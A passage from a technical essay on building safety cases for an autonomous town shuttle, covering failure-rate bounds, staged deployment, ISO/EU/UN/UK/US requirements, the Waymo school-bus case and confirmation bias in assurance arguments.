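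Burton and McDermid ask how a team can tell a real change from a temporary one. If encounters are independent, chance alone will push this indicator over 240 about one week in 600. With 50 such indicators, the team would get a false alarm about every three months, which is tolerable if the first response is an investigation rather than a shutdown.

An indicator needs a written assumption, but it doesn't need a list of everything that could violate it. Comparing camera and laser distances could have exposed the problem with hopping kangaroos even if nobody had anticipated hopping. Uber's software could have counted how often it reclassified objects on ordinary journeys, long before the fatal crash. Burton and McDermid concede, however, that people often recognise a useful leading indicator only after something has gone wrong.

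### What ten million safe kilometres show

Unlike lists and indicators, injury counts cover causes that nobody has thought of, because an injury counts whatever caused it. Suppose a manufacturer's shuttles drive 10 million kilometres without seriously injuring anyone. By the zero-failure formula, the rate of serious injuries is at most 3 / 10,000,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometre, with 95% confidence. This limit covers mirrors, software errors and unforeseen causes together.

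The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per kilometre is one of the few numerical limits on harm from ontological uncertainty, but it is loose. At an average of 10 kilometres an hour, it equals 3 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, which is 30 times the 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour that Burton and McDermid mention. One hundred shuttles, each covering 150 kilometres a day, would have to run for almost two years to establish it.

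Uber's record in Tempe was much weaker. Its test vehicles had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or around 900,000 kilometres in total. Even if the software had driven all of those trips without help, a record with no deaths would have supported an upper limit no lower than about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per kilometre. That is about 800 times the rate that Gottschalk and colleagues give for human drivers in Germany.

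Injury counts are also slow to reveal a hazard. The Waymo cars that passed school buses did not hit anyone, so the hazard appeared in a record of traffic violations but would not have appeared in a record of injuries.

### After an update or in a new town

The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ applies only to the software and streets that were tested, so the count restarts at zero after a software update.

Suppose the manufacturer updates its 100 shuttles every six weeks. Each version drives about 630,000 kilometres, which supports a limit of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, 16 times looser than before. More years of service won't tighten that limit. The combined record still limits the average rate across all versions, but one bad version could account for most of that average. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, all of them on software that predated its August release.

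To carry over the old limit, the manufacturer has to argue that the update cannot make the shuttle more dangerous. This may be easy for a new colour scheme on the passenger display, but it is much harder for a retrained network, whose behaviour can change on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. If engineers have separate evidence that the rate has at most doubled, the limit becomes 6 × 10⁻⁷.

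A new town can keep part of the old evidence. Suppose it resembles the old one except that trams run along 5% of the route. If the old limit still holds for the other 95%, the manufacturer can keep the overall rate below 6 × 10⁻⁷ by showing that the rate beside trams is at most

(6 × 10⁻⁷ − 0.95 × 3 × 10⁻⁷) / 0.05 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per kilometre.

This requires driving about 480,000 kilometres beside trams without a serious injury. The result combines two limits, each with 95% confidence, so the overall confidence is at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that trams are the only relevant difference, and the manufacturer may not know what else has changed.

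### Releasing the shuttle in stages

Evidence from driving 10 million kilometres with passengers cannot exist before passenger service begins. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, addresses this problem by putting into mathematical form the common practice of starting small and expanding only while nothing goes wrong.

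A simplified version of the argument starts with a prior confidence θ that the shuttle is so safe that it will practically never injure anyone seriously. Otherwise, it has some unknown injury rate *r*. After *n* kilometres without a serious injury, the chance of at least one in the next *m* kilometres is

(1 − θ)(e^(−*rn*) − e^(−*r*(*n*+*m*))) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−*rn*))

As in conservative Bayesian inference, the team assumes the least favourable value of *r*. A very high rate would probably have caused an injury already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between. The result depends only on θ and on the length of the next stage relative to the distance already driven.

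| Length of the next stage | θ = 50% | θ = 90% | θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the past distance | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Equal to the past distance | 17% | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Ten times the past distance | 40% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

A team with 90% prior confidence can therefore justify a short next stage with much less evidence than it would need for a lifetime of service, even when the long-run rate remains uncertain.

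The argument holds only if the shuttle and its surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next, and if the operator would notice every serious injury. The team also has to justify θ from design and testing, because the argument already counts the safe kilometres as evidence. After an update, the team needs a new θ. The first stage has no earlier kilometres to count, so the chance of an injury could be as high as 1 − θ, or 10% in this example.

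A human operator on board can reduce the risk in that stage, but the Tempe crash showed how unreliable an operator can be. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but also that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber later put two people in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away.

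Staging also limits the harm done while the company fixes a fault. Suppose a fault causes one serious injury per million kilometres and the company takes 56 days to fix it, as Waymo did with its August release. In that time, ten shuttles would drive 84,000 kilometres, with 0.08 further injuries expected, while a thousand would drive 8.4 million kilometres, with 8.4 expected. A company that grows its fleet tenfold should therefore be able to take the fleet out of service in a tenth of the time, to keep the expected harm the same.

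### Who bears the risk of learning?

Staging doesn't prevent the first injury. If the shuttle is dangerous, the team may not find out until someone in the street is hurt, and that person never agreed to take part. The benefits go largely to the company and to later passengers.

Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November after software updates, and that its lawyer objected to Waymo endangering students while it worked on a fix. In one recording, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times.

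Waymo refused, according to the district. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief replied that there had been no collisions and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year.

This reply has some merit, because people who can't take a robotaxi may drive or ride in an ordinary car instead, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. But the comparison should use violations per encounter, because a much larger number of human drivers would commit more violations even if each were more careful. Waymo's published statement gives only "thousands" of encounters a week, with no matching figure for human drivers.

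The district's request was also modest. It would have restricted the ODD for a few hours on school days, one of the measures Burton and McDermid recommend when monitoring exposes a weakness. Even if Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on average, that would not justify continuing to expose children to a known fault that the company could avoid by changing its operating hours.

Before service begins, the shuttle team can specify in its safety case which events would suspend the service near the school, who has the authority to suspend it, and what evidence is needed to restart it. Parents and the school should have a say in those conditions, since the children would bear much of the risk.

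## What do standards and regulators ask for under each kind?

Together, the main standards and regulations for automated driving call for failure rates, tests in listed situations and monitoring after release. These roughly match statistical, scenario and ontological uncertainty, though no document groups its requirements under those names. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, comes closest to the three-way division.

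### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, based on whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are from the shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight, for whom the shuttle stops | Area 2: a pedestrian in low sun, whom it may miss |
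| Unknown | Area 4: a man carrying a cello, before anyone had thought of him | Area 3: a large mirror, before two people carried one across the road |

Developers shrink Area 2 by improving the design or restricting the ODD. They shrink Area 3 by searching for unknown scenarios, which then become known, so developers can deal with them the same way. Clause 10 of the standard covers evaluating known scenarios, and Clause 11 covers evaluating unknown ones.

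The standard's Area 2 can contain both statistical and scenario uncertainty, even though the two need different evidence. The team can use an almanac and local weather records to work out how often low sun will face the shuttle, but it has no such source for fire hoses.

Ontological uncertainty is only one part of the unknown areas. Suppose the shuttle fails only when it meets a child in heavy rain at night. The team has all three values on its list but has never tested them together, so this hazard is in Area 3 although nothing is missing from the team's model. The unexplained stop on an empty road also belongs in Area 3, as recognised ignorance, until someone finds its cause. A team that labels all of Area 3 "ontological" will overlook gaps it could close with a few more tests.

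### No limit for what remains unknown

Under ISO 21448, developers have to argue that unknown triggering conditions are unlikely enough to be acceptable. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a quantitative limit for that likelihood. They also object that it does not address resilience to the conditions that remain and covers only technical causes, leaving out failures of management and regulation.

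The standard's example on needless emergency braking sets a limit that covers all causes, including unknown ones, but doesn't specify how much of the permitted risk may come from unknown causes.

A separate limit for the unknown would also be harder to verify than the overall limit. Suppose the team accepts one death in ten million hours and has shown that known situations use up at most 40% of that limit. Unknown causes may then account for no more than 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. By the zero-failure formula, verifying this with 95% confidence takes 50 million hours without a death from an unknown cause, whereas verifying the overall limit takes 30 million hours without any death.

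### Standards and guidance

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but regulators rely on them. For example, EU assessors of driverless vehicles must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448.

ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, contains the firmest statistical requirement. For the most dangerous hazards, its target is that random hardware failures violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). For design errors, it relies on a disciplined development process rather than a target rate.

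ISO published two documents after Burton and McDermid wrote their report. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how developers choose and check training data. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating a complete automated driving system.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address. It also requires safety performance indicators, but it leaves the acceptable failure rate to the developer.

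The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published the guidance *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* in 2022. It also covers systems other than vehicles, such as software for medical diagnosis. Objective ARC1-2, "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", addresses ontological uncertainty in the software. Objective PLT1-2 requires developers to define acceptably safe behaviour, which concerns specification uncertainty. The club's working group cautions that the objectives are not yet "proven through use".

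### What EU law requires of the shuttle

In the EU, the shuttle would need approval before it could carry passengers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to driverless vehicles on a predefined route or in a predefined area, and to cars that park themselves. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's safety argument, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and runs or witnesses tests.

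The application form has an entry for "Uncertainty of the results" but does not divide uncertainty into kinds. The definition of critical scenarios includes conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a scenario in the legal sense can have a known frequency.

Manufacturers have to show that their vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, first overall and then in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison is a statistical requirement.

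The team may be able to compare the shuttle with a human driver in a single scenario even when nobody knows how often that scenario occurs. The risk from hoses is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of harm in each. If the shuttle and a human driver would meet hoses equally often, the number of encounters cancels out, and the team only has to compare the chances of harm. It could put a hose on the test track and have both the shuttle and local bus drivers approach it.

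The regulation also contains a minimum list of scenarios, with exact values. For road users who enter the vehicle's path, the values correspond to this formula for the shortest time to collision at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash:

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here *v* is the relative speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For a shuttle with standing passengers, β is 2.4 metres per second squared when another vehicle cuts in, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.12 seconds. At 20 kilometres an hour, the threshold is 1.32 seconds. For pedestrians, β is 6 metres per second squared, which lowers the threshold at the same speed to about 0.62 seconds, or 3.5 metres. The law therefore allows a greater risk of passengers falling when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian.

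A child who runs out from behind a parked van two metres ahead is inside that threshold. But a separate rule for hidden pedestrians requires the vehicle to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Read literally, that rule would require a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h to stop completely, which it can't do in two metres. The team would have to make the shuttle slow down beside parked vans, or document and justify different values, which the regulation permits if in-service data support them.

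In another required test, the vehicle must not brake hard for a "passable object", such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The regulation defines this as an object the vehicle can roll over without unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. A fire hose in use is not passable by this definition, even if it lies flat, but a camera cannot detect the consequences of driving over it.

Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios, with parameter values beyond those in existing databases, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" situations. For other situations, the regulation relies on general measures. The vehicle must recognise when it is outside its ODD and come to a safe stop, and the manufacturer must have processes for dealing with new traffic scenarios and with safety gaps discovered after registration.

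One of these measures requires a vehicle to aim to stop after a collision and not to resume driving until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, self-checks alone might not have helped, because the car's software did not correctly represent the woman underneath it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path when driving at up to 30 kilometres an hour in a parking area. The Commission considered it appropriate to begin lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type with this use. The new rules require tests with the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer chooses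 this object, so an assessor should ask whether anyone smaller, such as a crawling toddler, could be in the car park.

### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions: UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which is also open to countries with other systems, such as the United States.

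The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The underlying agreement gives them six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UNECE (2026), the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists a guidance document on how to apply the regulation, which was due before the forum in November 2026.

The two versions rely less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A system has to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving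 systems*. The draft prescribes no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

That benchmark is hard to turn into a crash rate because mileage figures for careful drivers are lacking. A team can instead compare its system with a model of a careful driver in individual scenarios, but it then has to justify its choice of model.

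The negotiators also had to decide what counts as a road user. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, which campaigns for animals, proposed including animals in the definition. Others replied that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to July. Until they settle it, a team counting harmed "road users" can't be sure whether to include animals.

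### Britain and the United States

Burton and McDermid describe a proposal by Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to assess safety in two stages. Before deployment, the manufacturer submits a safety case showing how its vehicle will follow the road rules, avoid crashes that would be its fault and handle the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). Once the vehicle is in service, a regulator compares its accident rate with a target. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to prove a very low accident rate before deployment.

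The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach in Great Britain. Section 2 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and section 38 requires it to monitor the vehicles' performance. The Act doesn't specify a failure rate. For Northern Ireland, a UK government memorandum sets out the implications of the EU regulation, so a manufacturer can't assume that one set of rules covers the whole UK.

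In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve the vehicles before sale. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft UN text, including how it might relate to future American rules. For now, federal law mostly deals with uncertainty after something has gone wrong, as with Waymo and the school buses, although states such as California also require permits.

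### Where to find each requirement

The documents don't use these names for the three kinds of uncertainty, so the table groups their requirements by content. A dash means the document has no distinct requirement of that kind.

| Instrument | Statistical | Scenario | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Rate of random hardware failures (Part 5, Clause 9) | Hazard analysis of driving situations (Part 3, Clause 6) | – |
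| ISO 21448 (2022) | Validation targets (Clause 9) | Known scenarios (Clause 10) | Unknown scenarios (Clause 11), monitoring (Clause 13) |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Testing of the AI system (Clause 12) | Data that cover the intended use (Clause 11) | Measures during operation (Clause 14) |
| UL 4600 | Safety performance indicators (Section 16) | Hazards and risk assessment (Section 6) | Indicators that reveal false assumptions (Section 16) |
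| Safety Critical Systems Club | – | Definition of safe behaviour (PLT1-2) | Inputs unlike the training data (ARC1-2) |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Acceptance criteria (Annex II, 7.1.1) | Listed and generated scenarios (Annex III, Part 1) | Gaps found after registration (Annex III, Part 2, 5.5) |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | – | Behaviour of road users and animals (Annex 5) | Monitoring and reporting in service |
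| Great Britain | Comparison with careful drivers (2024 Act, section 2) | – | Monitoring (2024 Act, section 38) |
| United States (federal) | – | – | Recalls for safety defects (49 U.S.C. 30118–30120) |

The last column mostly lists duties to notice and respond. No document in the table sets a number for the risk from what nobody has thought of.

### One death in ten million hours

In a footnote to the EU regulation, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing a system to market. It bases this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

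Burton and McDermid describe the target as 10⁻⁷ *hazardous events* per hour, which would be much stricter than the footnote's target. If one hazardous event in 100 killed someone, the footnote would allow 10⁻⁵ such events per hour, a hundred times as many. A safety case that cites the figure should specify what the figure counts.

Because the EU criterion is set per hour, it also allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. At an average of 10 kilometres an hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 100 million kilometres. According to figures from Gottschalk and colleagues, human drivers in Germany cause no more than one death in 250 million kilometres. A shuttle averaging 10 kilometres an hour could therefore meet the criterion while killing people two and a half times as often per kilometre as human drivers do. The two rates match at 25 kilometres an hour. The regulation calls for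 a comparison with similar transport services, so the team should look for data on town buses before it adopts the general figure.

Test driving alone can't establish the figure before approval, because 100 shuttles driving 15 hours a day would take 55 years to complete the 30 million hours without a death. Even 1,500 shuttles, the most of one type that the EU allows a manufacturer to register in a year, would need more than three and a half years of driving on unchanged software.

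The team could use injuries instead, since they are more common. If comparable vehicles injure 50 people for each one they kill, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The team could show that rate by running the same 100 shuttles for about 13 months without an injury. But the ratio may differ for a driverless vehicle. Waymo's published figures imply about 60 injury crashes for each serious one, compared with 18 for human drivers, although Waymo's ratio is based on only about three serious crashes.

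A manufacturer will have to combine such figures with component tests, simulation and scenario results, and the authority will have to judge whether the combination is convincing. Under the EU regulation, the authority does this by spot-checking that the argument is "understandable and logical", that the vehicle implements it and that the validation plans are robust. Approval therefore means that the authority has accepted the argument for a risk level that nobody will have measured until the vehicles have been in service for years.

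## How do the three kinds of evidence fit together in one safety case?

An approval authority has to decide whether failure rates, scenario tests and monitoring plans together support the claim that the shuttle is safe enough. Each may look convincing by itself but depend on an assumption that another part of the safety case contradicts.

Burton and Herd set out a complete argument for a function built with machine learning. Their top claim is a safety contract under which the network's output meets its guarantee for every input that fits the stated assumptions, apart from an acceptable rate of failures. (Hardware faults and programming errors need a separate argument.) To support the top claim, developers must show that they have found the network's functional insufficiencies and either reduced them or compensated for them elsewhere. The argument rests on five further claims.

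| Claim about | What developers have to show | A question for the shuttle team |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They understand the possible inputs well enough to write complete requirements | Does "pedestrian" include a child on a scooter? |
| Data | The images suit the task and have accurate labels | Did the supplier film streets like ours in the rain? |
| Design | This kind of network can do the task, and other parts of the vehicle catch its remaining errors | Does the network behave the same after engineers shrink it to fit the on-board computer? |
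| Measured performance | The trained network meets its requirements in tests | Is recall at least 98%? |
| Operation | The operator will find and correct weaknesses that emerge in service | Could a fix for one weakness make another worse? |

A measure that strengthens one claim can weaken another. Computer-generated images reduce labelling errors, because the program records where it draws each pedestrian, but add doubt about how closely the images resemble real streets. Formal verification can prove that no small change to a given image alters the network's output, which testing can't do. However, someone has to choose the images, and that choice depends on assumptions about the street.

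### Context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd look for doubts about each claim at three points, using a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. For the detector's measured recall of 99.5%, the *context* is what the team took for granted, such as the route and the weather. The *evidence* is the count, which could be wrong if the labels are wrong. The *inference* is the step from recall to safety, which can fail even if the count is perfect. A detector could reach 99.5% by missing everyone in one frame out of 200, which would hardly matter, or by missing one of 200 people in every frame until the shuttle hit her.

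At each point, developers need grounds for their claims, a list of the remaining doubts, and a reason to think those doubts are too small to matter. Burton and Herd apply this to a deep network that recognises pedestrians, and grade the uncertainty using Dow's levels.

| Claim | Point | Problem | Uncertainty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team has defined the possible inputs well enough | Evidence | Nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian | Severe, possibly ignorance (level 4) | Detect every obstacle, restrict the environment, keep collecting observations in service |
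| The requirements are complete and consistent | Inference | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause harm | Doubt about completeness and validity (level 3) | Analyse safety using measured performance |
| Other parts of the vehicle catch the remaining errors | Context | Without a definition of normal inputs, nobody can define unusual ones | As in the first row, and the network is hard to interpret | As in the first row |
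| Same claim | Evidence | It is hard to measure how well a detector of unusual inputs works | Weak confidence at levels 3 and 4, because such inputs are rare and ill-defined | Run dedicated tests, including with artificial images |
| Same claim | Inference | Unusual inputs may not be what causes the failures | Too little insight into the true causes | Test whether unusual inputs cause errors, and estimate how often they occur |

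The first row matters most because its problem carries over into the third row and makes the fourth harder. If the shuttle detects every obstacle, the team can replace a question about people with a question about geometry, namely whether anything solid and taller than ten centimetres is in the shuttle's path. The shuttle then responds in the same way to a child on a scooter, a man in a bear costume and a wheelie bin.

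This has a drawback, because the shuttle also needs to anticipate who might step into its path. To slow down for a woman at the kerb but not for the lamp post next to her, it has to tell them apart. This distinction matters less at low speed. At 10 kilometres an hour the shuttle stops in under a second, and in that time a person walks a little over a metre. The team can leave that much room beside the kerb where the street is wide enough, and slow the shuttle further where it isn't.

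Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but developers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. A shuttle that relies on a deep network alone to recognise pedestrians in a busy town would be in this group. The team would have a chance of making its case if the shuttle had a simple rule for obstacles and a narrow ODD.

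### A safety case for the shuttle

Suppose the town accepts a limit of one collision with a pedestrian per million encounters. For a single shuttle with 2,000 encounters a week, that is about one collision in ten years. The team limits the speed to 10 kilometres an hour wherever people cross, avoids the road outside the station, and adds a laser scanner to apply the ten-centimetre rule.

First the team drives the route for 15 weeks, with a person on board ready to brake. The camera system misses nobody in 30,000 encounters, so by the zero-failure formula it misses at most one person in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Then the team switches the camera off on a test track, and the scanner stops the shuttle in all 300 runs. The scanner therefore fails at most once in 100 runs, again with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives

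1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

with at least 90% confidence, provided that the scanner works as well after a camera miss as it did on the track.

This is only one of the three branches that support the top claim.

| | Failure rate | Listed situations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The shuttle hits a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a million | The shuttle stays safe in all 200 situations on the list | A situation that nobody thought of is unlikely to injure anyone before the team can respond |
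| **Evidence** | 30,000 encounters on the route and 300 runs on the track | Track tests that cover every pair of values for light, weather, person, position and speed, with simulation for the other combinations | The ODD limits, a monitor that compares camera and scanner, and a stopping rule |
| **Assumption that carries it** | The scanner works as well after a camera miss as on the track | The shuttle behaves similarly between the tested values | The first encounter does no serious harm, and someone notices that it was new |
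| **Finding that would defeat it** | An object that deceives both sensors | A failure in any listed situation | An injury without any warning from the monitor or the footage |

The stopping rule has to be precise enough that nobody can dispute it afterwards. Excluding the road outside the station, the estimated share of events of a new type was 0.125%. At 160 events a day, reviewers should find no more than about six new types in four weeks. Under the team's rule, finding 12 or more in that time triggers a review of the ODD. If the expected number is about six, chance alone would trigger a review about once in six years.

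If the shuttle responds unsafely to any new type of event, the duty manager suspends the service the same day. Service resumes only after the team has tested the new situation and someone outside the team has accepted the result.

### What a mirror does to the calculation

The mirror from the shuttle's fifth month of service, which deceived both camera and scanner, shows how the branches depend on each other. Suppose people carry large mirrors across the route in one encounter out of 50,000, or about twice a year, and the shuttle fails to stop for one in ten of them. That adds a risk of

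1/50,000 × 1/10 = 2/1,000,000

or twice the limit for all collisions together.

This can happen even if both measured limits are correct. The camera may still miss fewer than one person in 10,000, and the scanner may still fail in fewer than one track run in 100. The product of the two limits is wrong because a mirror defeats both sensors at once, and the team had not considered mirrors. There was about a 55% chance that none of the 30,000 encounters would include one.

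More testing of the same kind would make the safety case look stronger without reducing the actual risk. With 3,000 successful track runs instead of 300, the calculated limit would fall to one collision in ten million encounters, but the risk from mirrors alone would still be 20 times that limit.

The other two branches do not correct the error. Passing all 200 listed situations does not help if none includes a mirror. The monitor compares the camera's estimate of free space with the scanner's, and here both report free space. The speed limit protects the carriers by giving the shuttle a chance to stop when it finally detects their feet.

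The argument holds only if all three branches hold, so assessors should not average their confidence in the branches. If an assessor is 99% confident in each of the first two and 50% confident in the third, the average is 83%, but the chance that all three hold is at most 50%.

### A team that wants to pass

The count of zero misses also depends on the judgment of a team that would like it to be zero. Suppose the person on board braked for a cyclist in week nine. The team then has to decide whether the shuttle would have braked by itself half a second later. If they decide it would not have, there was one miss, the upper limit for the camera rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the safety case no longer meets its target.

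*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. People who develop a safety case are prone to it because they set out to show that the system is safe.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod exploded in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". He also criticised people for assuming safety when they should have been managing risk.

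Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, made related criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several complaints about safety cases, including confirmation bias, a lack of guidance on building effective arguments, and poor treatment of uncertainty. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

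Leveson wrote in her paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. The consultant Peter Wilkinson challenged this claim in his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. A comparison between industries is weak evidence, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation.

The complaint about bias is harder to dismiss. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend research on safety cases and reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they consider confirmation bias one of the credible objections.

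### Writing down what would prove the case wrong

The main reply is to make the search for objections part of the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) compares these objections, called defeaters, to hazards: engineers should search for them systematically, record them, and show how they dealt with each one. An *undercutting* defeater undermines the support for a claim. For example, if the shuttle team tested an older version of the software, the result may not apply to the new one. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle driving past a pedestrian without slowing down.

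Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be *deductive*, so that the upper claim must be true if the claims beneath it are. The step from "the shuttle is safe in each of 200 situations" to "the shuttle is safe" isn't deductive. The team can make it deductive by adding the claim that the list contains every situation that matters, but that claim needs evidence too. During development, Bloomfield and Rushby would let the team insert a placeholder meaning "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it. For a town street, proof could never replace the placeholder, so the gap would have to stay visible for the assessor to judge.

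They also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure they describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[ P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c) ] / [ P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c) ]

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | ¬*c*) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence.

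Suppose the shuttle team claims that its list omits no harmful type of event, and cites 20,000 recorded events, none of an unlisted harmful type. If the claim is true, this result was certain. If a missing type occurs once in 5,000 events, the chance of seeing none in the record is about 1.8%, and the measure is 0.96. If it occurs once in ten million events, the chance is 99.8%, and the measure is 0.001. The record is therefore strong evidence against a common omission but very weak evidence against a rare one.

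Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such values, and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. In their example, which needs no arithmetic, a team has checked its method for judging test results only on the previous version of a system, so the check has no weight for any requirement that has changed since. Similarly, the way Waymo's cars stopped at school buses before August 2025 was poor evidence about the release that changed how the cars predicted other road users.

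They also suggest a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The shuttle team could ask a second group to argue that the shuttle will hit someone within a year, and give them the footage, the logs and access to a bus driver. This group would have a reason to classify the braking for the cyclist as a miss.

Others have extended or adapted these methods:

- *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the possibility that "personal bias has affected the case" among its defeaters.
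- *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds *contextual doubt*, which concerns outside factors and assumptions about the place where people will use the system. It suggests monitoring the safety case in service as one way to manage such doubt.
- UL 4600 supplies ready-made doubts. Mjeda and Botterweck (2020), in *Uncertainty Entangled*, describe its prompts as "epistemic defeaters" and give the example of asking whether developers have considered black ice.
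- *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development* (2026) criticises traditional safety cases for concentrating on positive assertions, and proposes *dialectic* arguments for cars, in which objections appear beside the claims they challenge.

All this makes bias easier to spot, but a team can still choose objections that it knows how to answer. A safety case with 300 resolved defeaters looks thorough even if the team wrote all 300 itself. An assessor could ask who raised each defeater and how many led to a design change. If none did, the team probably didn't search seriously for objections.

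Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion for a finished case is also hard to reconcile with ontological uncertainty. They call a justified belief *indefeasible* when its holders have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. By their account, a belief is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. No safety case for a vehicle on public streets could meet that criterion if it were taken literally. A workable reading is that the search for doubts must be good enough that assessors find no further credible ones, but then the criterion is about the quality of the search, and people will disagree about when to stop.

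No single score would settle the disagreement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's later position that confidence must take into account the support for a case, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. A subjective-logic score for the shuttle could help in assessing the support, but would not replace assessing the objections and remaining doubts.

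### Causal world models

The branches can also contradict each other because different people built them using different descriptions of the street. For the shuttle, "night" might begin at sunset in the test records, at a certain light level in the monitor and at 8 p.m. in the timetable. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that perception software, simulators, monitors and safety cases may represent uncertainty and operating limits differently.

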